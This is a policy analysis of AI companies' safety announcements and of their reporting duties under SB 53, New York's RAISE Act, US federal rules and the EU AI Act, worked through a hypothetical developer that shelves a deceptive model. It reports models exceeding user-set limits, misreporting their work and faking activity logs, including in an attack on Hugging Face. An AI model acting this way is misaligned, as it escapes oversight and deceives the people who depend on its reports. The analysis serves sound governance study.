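Some observers regard safety announcements as marketing. In the Associated Press article *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators argue that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight, at a time when both need investors. Asked about OpenAI's motives, spokesperson Liz Bourgeois cited the company's training pause, which had been reported a day earlier. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years.

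Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that warnings about a future catastrophe draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing, for example in warfare. If Shoker is right, a company can be sincere about a future danger and still benefit from discussing it instead of present harm.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, told the BBC that she was shocked by the warnings Anthropic researchers posted that month. According to the Swedish business site Dagens PS, she also thought some of it might be PR and marketing ahead of the stock market listings. Anthropic's draft prospectus tells investors that the company expects the market to reward safe and trustworthy AI, so the company appears to accept that caution has commercial value. Its shares rose on the day it announced its training delay, though probably not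 only for that reason.

Marketing is a more plausible motive for a general warning than for cancelling a product, because a chief executive loses little by saying that AI might be dangerous one day. Dagens PS notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei had called for slower progress. The company explained that the call concerned only future models able to automate AI research entirely. That position is consistent, but it allowed Anthropic to advocate restraint without delaying anything it was about to sell.

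OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Developers at its conference the next day would have liked a better coding model, and admitting that the model sometimes ignored the limits users set was bad publicity. The company may have hoped that candour would earn it some trust, but it would surely have preferred to launch a model that worked.

### What an announcement can cost

Rivals can learn from an announcement what a company is working on and where it is stuck. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (Dye, 1986) treats such information separately because disclosing it changes what the firm will earn, not only what investors think of the firm. If OpenAI published exactly how its training had made a model more persistent and less obedient, competitors could avoid an expensive mistake. The public would benefit because fewer companies would build disobedient models, but OpenAI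 would lose an advantage over its competitors.

Statements about safety can also become evidence in court. On 18 September 2026, four paying chatbot users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in a federal court in California. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

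The alleged agreement was made largely in public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the leaders of the other three companies endorsed it the same day. Musk shared it about an hour after it appeared with the comment "Dario is right", according to Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026). The plaintiffs regard the essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance. They also cite a statement, signed in July by senior employees of several AI companies, that described the "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

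Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own for safety. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors, not similar decisions they reach separately. According to Legal 500's summary, the law firm Vinson & Elkins thinks that companies may lawfully run joint safety tests and share information about threats, but that an agreement to produce less comes close to the core of what antitrust law forbids. Two former officials, Álvaro Bedoya of the FTC and Jonathan Kanter of the Justice Department, agree that companies need no exemption to work together on safety.

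The suit is still at an early stage. In November the judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). A few friendly posts may not amount to an agreement. But OpenAI representatives have since told reporters that the company had talked with Anthropic and Google about pausing development, according to the Associated Press, and the plaintiffs' lawyers will presumably want to know what was said.

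The legal risk depends on how a company words its announcement. It is fairly safe for a company to say that it is delaying a model because the model failed its tests, but dangerous to offer a delay on the condition that a rival delays too. The conditional offer might do more to slow a race in which nobody wants to stop first, but it is also easy to mock. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge, which applied only if every rival slowed down too, as one the company would never have to keep.

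A second lawsuit uses the companies' warnings against them more directly. On 12 November four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California state court. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They rely on a state law against unfair competition and say they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat.

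Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens mostly with the defendants' own words. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". After listing such warnings, the plaintiffs add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." They also use Anthropic's warning, filed with the SEC two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Anthropic wrote it to protect itself from investors, and the nonprofits are using it to argue that the company should stop.

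A cancelled launch could be stronger evidence against a company than predictions or hacking incidents, because it concerns a particular model and a particular fault. If a similar fault in a model already on sale later harms a customer, a lawyer could cite the cancellation to argue that the company knew about the problem. American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, so that companies are not afraid to make repairs. That rule does not obviously protect a company that withholds a new model before anyone has been hurt.

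Government investigators can also use public statements. The FTC revealed on 30 September that it was investigating the AI industry. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) links the investigation to growing scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. On 14 October, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it wanted the companies' marketing materials as well as records of safety incidents and safeguards.

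The FTC can sue companies that deceive consumers. If it has a company's marketing materials and internal documents, it can compare what the company told customers about safety with what its staff had found. A company that exaggerates its caution therefore risks a lawsuit. A lawsuit is much less likely if the company makes no safety claims, which gives its lawyers a reason to recommend saying little.

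The FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives on 26 October, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). As of early November, it had not accused either company of breaking the law, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The European Commission has also questioned both companies about how they test and contain their models.

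Dye's argument depends on outsiders being unable to tell whether a firm has a result. Customers and journalists cannot compel a firm to reveal this, but Polinsky and Shavell note that a government can often find out, because it can issue subpoenas and make people testify under oath. However, what the FTC learns does not automatically become public. Its demands might also make companies hesitate to invite outside evaluators, whose notes could end up with a regulator. Infobae reports that the investigation also covers METR, the nonprofit that both companies had used to analyse incidents.

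### Telling a costly announcement from a cheap one

Announcing a safety delay is good evidence of caution only if a less cautious company would have lost a lot by making the same announcement. If nobody can check, a developer whose model is late for ordinary reasons can blame safety without losing anything. The length of a delay is therefore a poor guide to a company's caution unless outsiders know when the model would have launched had safety not been a concern.

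Outsiders can better judge how much a company loses from a delay when customers were about to buy the product. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rivals released competing models in that period, so the loss is plausible, although Anthropic was earning money from selected customers from April. The loss from Anthropic's later delay of a training run is harder to assess because no customer was waiting for it.

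A company also takes more risk if it sets the condition for going ahead before it knows the result. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's promise to extend the training delay "if we are not satisfied". That promise carries no such risk, because only Anthropic knows whether it is satisfied. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research is more precise, but Tech Trenches notes that the rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such work.

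A test score is more informative than a pass or fail result. *Test Design*, by DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, found that sellers who choose their own tests tend to favour simple pass/fail ones, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass. When OpenAI announced that GPT-6.1 Astra did not meet the bar, it reported a fail without revealing how high the bar was. A company that published both the score and the pass mark would find it awkward to release a worse model two months later.

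Independent auditors can also help by confirming that a model got a certain score on a certain test, but it is much harder for them to confirm that a company has no other results. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell assume that private auditors cannot certify that a firm lacks information. Similarly, an evaluator can confirm that a company cancelled one launch without establishing that it cancelled no others.

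A company can fake concern about safety more easily than it can fake spending on it. Dagens PS reports that Anthropic said about 6% of its research computing went to safety during a sample week in July. People outside the company can learn little from a single week that it chose. If Anthropic published the figure regularly and let someone check it, outsiders could see whether the share rose after the company said it was slowing down to work on safety.

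Grossman also suggested that sellers of products whose quality is hard to verify should offer a warranty against something everyone can observe. A buyer may not be able to judge how well a car is built, but can tell when it breaks down. An AI developer could promise to pay for the damage whenever one of its agents breaks into a system without permission. A company that knew its agents often did this would find the promise ruinous, so a company's willingness to make it would be some evidence that it expects few break-ins. The promise could cover a stolen database or a wrecked server, but not the catastrophes that Anthropic described to investors, because no developer could afford to pay for them.

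## Reporting duties in the United States

No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents (Random Lengths News, *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”*, 2026), let alone cancelled launches. Existing duties come mainly from the states, and California's matter most because OpenAI and Anthropic are based there.

In a hypothetical case, a large developer tests a new model and finds that it deceives users about the work it has done. The developer cancels the launch without announcing it, but its engineers keep using the model to write code. Do these reporting duties require the developer to tell anyone, and will the public find out?

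### Whom California's law covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Developers have more duties if they are "large", meaning that they and their affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer in the hypothetical is large, and its model is covered even if it never goes on sale.

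Nearly all the duties concern catastrophic risk, which has a narrow definition. A single incident must be capable of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
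- evade the control of its developer or user

This list does not clearly cover a model that lies to a customer about having finished a job. The lie might be an early sign that the model could evade control, which a careful developer would investigate. But a developer could also treat it as a quality fault, and most of SB 53 would then not apply. OpenAI described two faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its work, and the first is closer to the legal definition.

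### A framework the state can enforce

Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. It must explain how they review their assessments before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. Carnegie Endowment (2025) links the rules on internal use to growing concern about models that evade their controls.

The developer chooses the standards in its framework, but it must then follow them, and California can fine it if it doesn't. If a company promised in its framework to disclose every cancelled launch, the promise would be enforceable, which gives companies a good reason to leave it out.

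OpenAI and Anthropic each keep the document they wrote for regulators separate from their better-known safety policy. OpenAI's is its Frontier Governance Framework, and Anthropic's is the SB 53 compliance framework it published in December 2025. Anthropic's promise to publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model is significantly riskier is in its Responsible Scaling Policy rather than the compliance framework, so it is doubtful that California could enforce it.

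A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The developer in the hypothetical could therefore relax its own rules to let engineers keep using the model, but it could not do so secretly.

### Only a release triggers the public report

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card that contains this information is enough.

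The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The definition excludes use by the developer's own staff and giving the model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. The developer in the hypothetical therefore owes the public no report. If it repairs the model and releases it under another name, its report must cover the repaired version but not the failed one.

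A restricted release counts as deployment, even if only a few customers get access. Anthropic probably deployed Claude Mythos Preview in the legal sense when it let its Project Glasswing partners use the model to find flaws in their software. If so, the law required Anthropic to publish at least a summary of its risk assessments. The 244-page card it published went far beyond that.

This trigger perversely requires a developer to publish more about a model it considers safe enough to sell than about one it considers too dangerous to sell but still uses. An earlier version of the bill would have narrowed the gap by requiring public disclosure of risk assessments for models used internally. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this requirement among the provisions removed in response to opponents. Legislators replaced it with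 confidential summaries.

### Confidential summaries of internal use

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They submit these summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. This duty is the most likely to apply to the hypothetical.

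The word "any" weakens the reporting duty, because the developer has to summarise only the assessments it has made. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), the legal researchers Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a report and the law sets no minimum requirements for that assessment, a company has a reason to do it badly or skip it. Matthews and Postlewaite found the same incentive in product testing. SB 53 reduces the problem somewhat by making developers publish their method of assessing internal use and then follow it.

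The summary could also omit the developer's plan to sell the model and its reason for changing its mind, which are the most important facts in the hypothetical. If the developer concluded that its engineers' use of the model creates little catastrophic risk, it could report that conclusion without mentioning either fact.

The public will not see the summaries, which are exempt from California's public records law, and the office must limit access to staff who need to know. Officials may pass incident reports and whistleblower reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but the provision allowing this does not mention the summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such restrictions confusing because assessments of non-public models are perhaps the most likely source of information that matters to national security.

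### When a test result becomes an incident

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form requires little more than a date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

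Most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. They include a theft of model weights or a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The exception is a clause on deception, which has several conditions:

- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.
- It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour.
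- The way it happened showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer in the hypothetical has nothing to report, because its model deceived users, or testers posing as users, and did so during a test. The developer might have to report if its engineers later caught the model falsifying a log so that a monitor would not stop it, because the model would then be deceiving its developer during ordinary work. Even then, the developer would make the first judgement on whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, and its report would be confidential.

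OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how high the threshold for reporting is. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The agents involved had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Snow may not have known this, since METR and Redwood Research did not publish their investigation until late August.

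Arnold and Llerena, writing shortly after the attack, thought it was debatable whether the model had been deceptive. They thought increased catastrophic risk was the harder condition to meet, because the attack had caused limited financial loss and no injuries. They object that the conditions are backwards, because officials often cannot tell whether a model was deceptive until they have the details that a report is supposed to provide.

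### What the company may say, and what its staff may say

SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt.

The developer in the hypothetical can stay silent. It might even get away with falsely blaming the cancellation on computing costs, because that is not necessarily a statement about catastrophic risk. It could still be liable under California's general law against deceptive business practices and, if it had public shareholders, under securities law.

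SB 53 gives some protection to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, and the employer may not retaliate or use a contract to stop them. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

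Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give each person who uses it monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

The tester who discovered the deception in the hypothetical probably holds a job covered by SB 53's protections. But cancelling a launch breaks no law and may make the public safer, so to be protected the tester would need to report something else, such as dangerous internal use or a missing summary. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who only uses the model, though an older California law protects employees generally when they report suspected violations to the authorities. The committee notes that late amendments removed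 contractors from the bill's protections. SB 53 also does not protect anyone who takes the story to a newspaper.

Federal securities rules add a little protection. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the commission that OpenAI's agreements did this. The rule would help the tester if the company had misled investors about the model, but not if it had only kept quiet about a dangerous model.

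### Enforcement so far

Only the attorney general can sue for a violation of SB 53, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which legislators cut from $10 million. That is less than a millionth of OpenAI's valuation in November. The lawsuit and the bad publicity would probably harm a company more than the fine.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation that a company had broken SB 53, over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). The model had reached OpenAI's threshold for high cybersecurity risk, and the group argued that OpenAI had not added the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this. The group could make its case because OpenAI had released the model and published documents about it. If OpenAI had cancelled the model, the group would have had nothing to compare with the framework.

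The public does not yet know how many incident reports or internal-use summaries developers have filed. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", Mission Local reports. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both reports will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. SB 53 does not require a similar report on the internal-use summaries, so the state's figures may never include the hypothetical case.

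California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has used broader powers to investigate OpenAI. He subpoenaed the company on 29 September (California Department of Justice, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*) and sued it on 16 November. The suit claims public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), which does not mention SB 53. The state alleges at least 80 cyber incidents besides the Hugging Face attack (Grande, 2026, *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing*).

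Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions. If the state's AI reporting law had worked as intended, the state would have needed to ask far fewer questions.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that under the law's approach, the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say. The law's provisions for checking are much weaker. The Office of Emergency Services receives a summary, but the law gives it no specific power to demand the full assessment or test the model.

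### Changes California is considering

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to convene experts who would recommend changes, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers loss of control like that in the Hugging Face case.

The experts reported in November. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists their recommendations, which include more incident reporting, a 48-hour deadline for critical incidents, and whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December.

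A shorter deadline would not change the hypothetical, because the developer has no incident to report. A wider definition of an incident would help only if it included alarming test results as well as accidents. Protecting former employees might matter more, since a researcher who resigned over the model could go to the attorney general with less to fear.

Newsom also signed two laws on auditing in September. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Better auditors would help settle who can check a company's account, but a developer would still need a reason to show them a model it had cancelled.

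### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 brought the act closer to SB 53.

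New York will still be stricter in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. They must also file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk, another law firm. Hochul's office announced maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

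New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, and its broad authority to write rules may be the most important difference from California's law. California's emergency office can make rules about which federal standards may substitute for its incident reports, but it cannot change the list of incidents. Arnold and Llerena consider rulemaking power essential because nobody can predict which information about AI will matter in two years.

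For now, the developer in the hypothetical would be treated much the same in New York as in California. The two states define critical safety incidents identically, so the developer does not have to file a report in New York either, and the state's 72-hour deadline does not apply. The department could conceivably use its rulemaking power to learn more about unreleased models, but it has not yet had the chance to do so.

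Illinois uses the same definition in a law it passed in 2026. Illinois was the first state to require third-party safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). An auditor with good access could find a cancelled model that nobody had reported to the state.

President Trump issued an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*. Bills in Congress could also override some of those laws.

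### The federal rule that covered unreleased models

The federal government briefly required some AI developers to report on their models whether or not they launched them. In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to order developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted.

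Developers had to report whether they were training or planning to train such a model, how they protected its weights, and how it had performed in red-team tests. The order addressed weapons and hacking, but also models that might escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation".

In September 2024 the department proposed that companies report every quarter. It had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 (PPC Land, 2026).

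If the rule had survived, the developer in the hypothetical would probably have had to report its test results because it had trained the model, even though it cancelled the launch. However, it could have argued that lying to users was not the kind of deception the order covered. The report would have been confidential, so the public would not have learned of the cancellation, but the government would have known that the model existed and how it had performed in its tests.

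### Voluntary federal testing

Since then, federal officials have relied on agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models for risks to national security. In August 2024, under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart published evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both of which were already on sale.

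On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a further review. According to Newsday, the government can examine the most advanced models for up to a month before public release, but developers do not have to take part. The blogger Alex Goryachev writes in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (2026) that officials went over the details with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in early August, and that the arrangement includes confidentiality terms.

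The public could not read those terms. On 9 September, a group of advocates described the framework as a confidential process and asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A testing programme is hard to judge when both its rules and its results are private.

In the hypothetical case, officials' knowledge would depend on when the developer cancelled the launch. If it had already submitted the model for review, federal testers might have found the deception themselves. If it cancelled earlier, it would have had little reason to submit the model because there was no release to prepare for. A company can also tell officials informally, as OpenAI did in August when it delayed the first Astra model, but it is not required to.

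### The White House accord

Executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. They agreed to outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models' behavior. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that the accord seems to have no legal force and that no body has a stated role in enforcing it. The White House called it a "statement of principles", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

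The companies agreed on some dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that by 31 December each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. They are also to announce a process for setting up internal controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

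None of these milestones requires an auditor to publish its findings or send them to the government. Companies may choose to release the findings, but for now the public can expect to learn about the control process rather than what auditors find.

In the hypothetical case, an auditor could still help if the company let it examine internal models. The auditor would be the first outsider to learn of the deception, and it could press the company to stop using the model or restrict what the model could do. How hard it presses may depend on who pays it. At a California Senate hearing, METR's Rif Saurous said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers, CalMatters reports. For this reason, California's experts suggested that the state consider assigning auditors to companies.

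The planned controls also suit some faults better than others. The White House wants them to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". That is a fair description of what happened to Hugging Face, but it hardly covers a model that accesses only the systems it should and misrepresents its work.

The administration's AI task force plans to develop ways for companies to warn the government about "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Failed safety tests might count as "other issues". But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting NDTV covered, and a company could ignore a voluntary warning system without breaking any law or rule.

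The accord could have some indirect legal effect, because the Federal Trade Commission could sue a company that falsely advertised that it followed it. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is on the task force, so he should know what the companies promised.

### The hypothetical under each regime

| Regime | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Public or confidential | Penalty | Must the developer report the cancelled model? |
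|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 transparency report | Making a new model available to third parties | The public | By the time of release | Public, with redactions | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| SB 53 internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Confidential | Up to $1 million per violation | It must summarise any such assessment, but need not mention the cancellation |
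| SB 53 incident report | A critical safety incident | California's Office of Emergency Services; another authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Confidential, with anonymised annual totals | Up to $1 million per violation | No, unless the model later deceives its developer in a way that meets every condition |
| RAISE Act incident report, from January 2027 | The same kinds of incident | New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No public report of the individual case expected | Up to $1 million for a first violation | No, with the same exception |
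| 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025 | Training a model above the threshold, or planning to | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | Confidential | Never settled in a final rule | Probably yes |
| Federal testing agreements and the June 2026 review | The developer's decision to take part | Federal testers | Up to 30 days before release, under the June order | Mostly confidential | None | No |
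| White House accord | Signing it | The company's own auditor and board committee | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | No commitment to publish findings | None stated | No, though the auditor may find out |

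## Reporting duties in the European Union, the United Kingdom and China

In the European Union, developers of the most powerful AI models may have to tell regulators about a model before they finish training it. The hypothetical developer from the previous section finds that its model deceives users, so it cancels the launch, announces nothing, and lets its engineers keep using the model to write code. If it had planned to sell the model in Europe, EU officials should already know that the model exists, but it is much less certain that they would learn that it failed.

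### Notifying the Commission

The EU's AI Act has its strictest rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. A model falls into this class by default if its training takes more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. *Article 52* of the Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of the model passing that threshold or of learning that it will.

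Developers book computing power long in advance, so they usually know early whether a model will exceed the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask them to estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run starts, and to notify the Commission then if the estimate is above the threshold. The Commission can fine a company that fails to notify it.

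The notification mainly has to give the amount of computing, to two significant figures, and explain how the developer estimated it. It need not include safety test results, most of which won't exist yet. Article 52 doesn't require the developer to notify the Commission again if it cancels the launch. The Commission has to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but a model's name on the list would not reveal that the developer had changed its plans.

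A developer that never meant to sell its model might not have to notify anyone. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, defines a "provider" as a company that develops a model and also places it on the market. The developer in the hypothetical planned to sell its model, so it would have trouble using this argument for the period before it cancelled.

### When internal use counts as the market

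Most other duties also depend on "placing on the market", which means supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not customers pay. Access through a website, app or cloud service counts, so a restricted release to a few European companies probably would too.

The Commission's guidelines also count a model as on the market when a company uses it only in-house, if that use is "essential for providing a product or service" to others or affects people's rights in the EU. If the engineers in the hypothetical use the failed model to maintain a chatbot with millions of European users, the Commission could argue that the model is on the market. The developer would answer that the new model is useful but not essential, because its engineers could do the same work with an older one.

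Another argument is that a model used inside a company is normally part of an AI system, with tools and permissions attached, and the Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Apollo Research is therefore unpersuaded by the objection that the Act covers models only once they are on the market. Under a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act, a company's own model counts as being on the market if the company builds it into its own system and puts that system into service, which supports Apollo's answer.

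However, the definition of "putting into service" refers to own use *in the Union*, so a coding agent that engineers use in Dublin would qualify more easily than one that only their colleagues in San Francisco use.

*Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a developer uses only internally, and calls the question open. The Commission's guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The period of internal use before release can be long. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

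### A failed version of a model already on sale

The developer's position is weaker if the failed model is a new version of one it already sells. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as a single model, whose lifecycle begins when that run starts. Any further training by the company is part of the same lifecycle, and the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers all of it.

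This could matter for GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI reportedly kept its base model for later versions of GPT-6. If GPT-6 Astra came from the same pre-training run, the version OpenAI withheld in September was, under EU law, part of a model that Europeans were already using. In that case, OpenAI could not say that the failed version had never come under the Act, but it could still say that it had complied by finding a risk and not releasing the version that carried it.

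A company has a better argument for telling the Commission nothing more if it cancels a model from a new pre-training run than if it cancels an update to an existing model. This distinction is strange because a wholly new model is likely to be less predictable than an update.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk only in general terms. Developers can show that they comply by following the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more questions from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su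 Anthropic e OpenAI*.

Signatories promise to go ahead with developing, selling or using a model only if they have judged its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, signatories must take the necessary steps, which can include keeping the model off the market, and then assess it again. The promise covers use as well as sale, so the developer in the hypothetical would have to judge the risks of its engineers' work acceptable before letting them continue.

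The fault in the hypothetical also fits the Code better than California's law. The Code defines deception as behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", who can include customers. A developer could still conclude that a model that exaggerates its progress on coding tasks poses no *systemic* risk, but it would have to follow the process it has described to the AI Office.

Before a launch, signatories write a Model Report for the AI Office. It covers far more than a typical system card:

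- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, with the safety margin and the conditions under which the justification would fail
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision
- all test results relevant to the systemic risks, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test
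- any available reports by outside evaluators
- the safeguards and their limitations
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random samples are especially useful because officials can use them to judge for themselves whether "deception" in a test meant lying or sloppy reporting. Nobody outside OpenAI could make that distinction for GPT-6.1 Astra.

The Code's passage on decisions is headed "Reasons for proceeding", and the Code does not require reasons for stopping. The report is due when a model goes on the market, so no report is required for a model that never reaches the market.

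| Document | When the AI Office receives it | What the developer must publish | If the model never reaches the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Within two weeks of knowing that training will cross the threshold | Nothing | Due if the developer was training the model for sale |
| Safety framework | Within five business days of approval | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks | Due anyway if the developer sells other models of this class |
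| Model Report | By the launch, or up to 15 business days later if the office trusts the developer and has an interim report | A summary, on the same condition | Not due |
| Serious incident report | Two to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement, depending on the harm | Nothing | Disputed |
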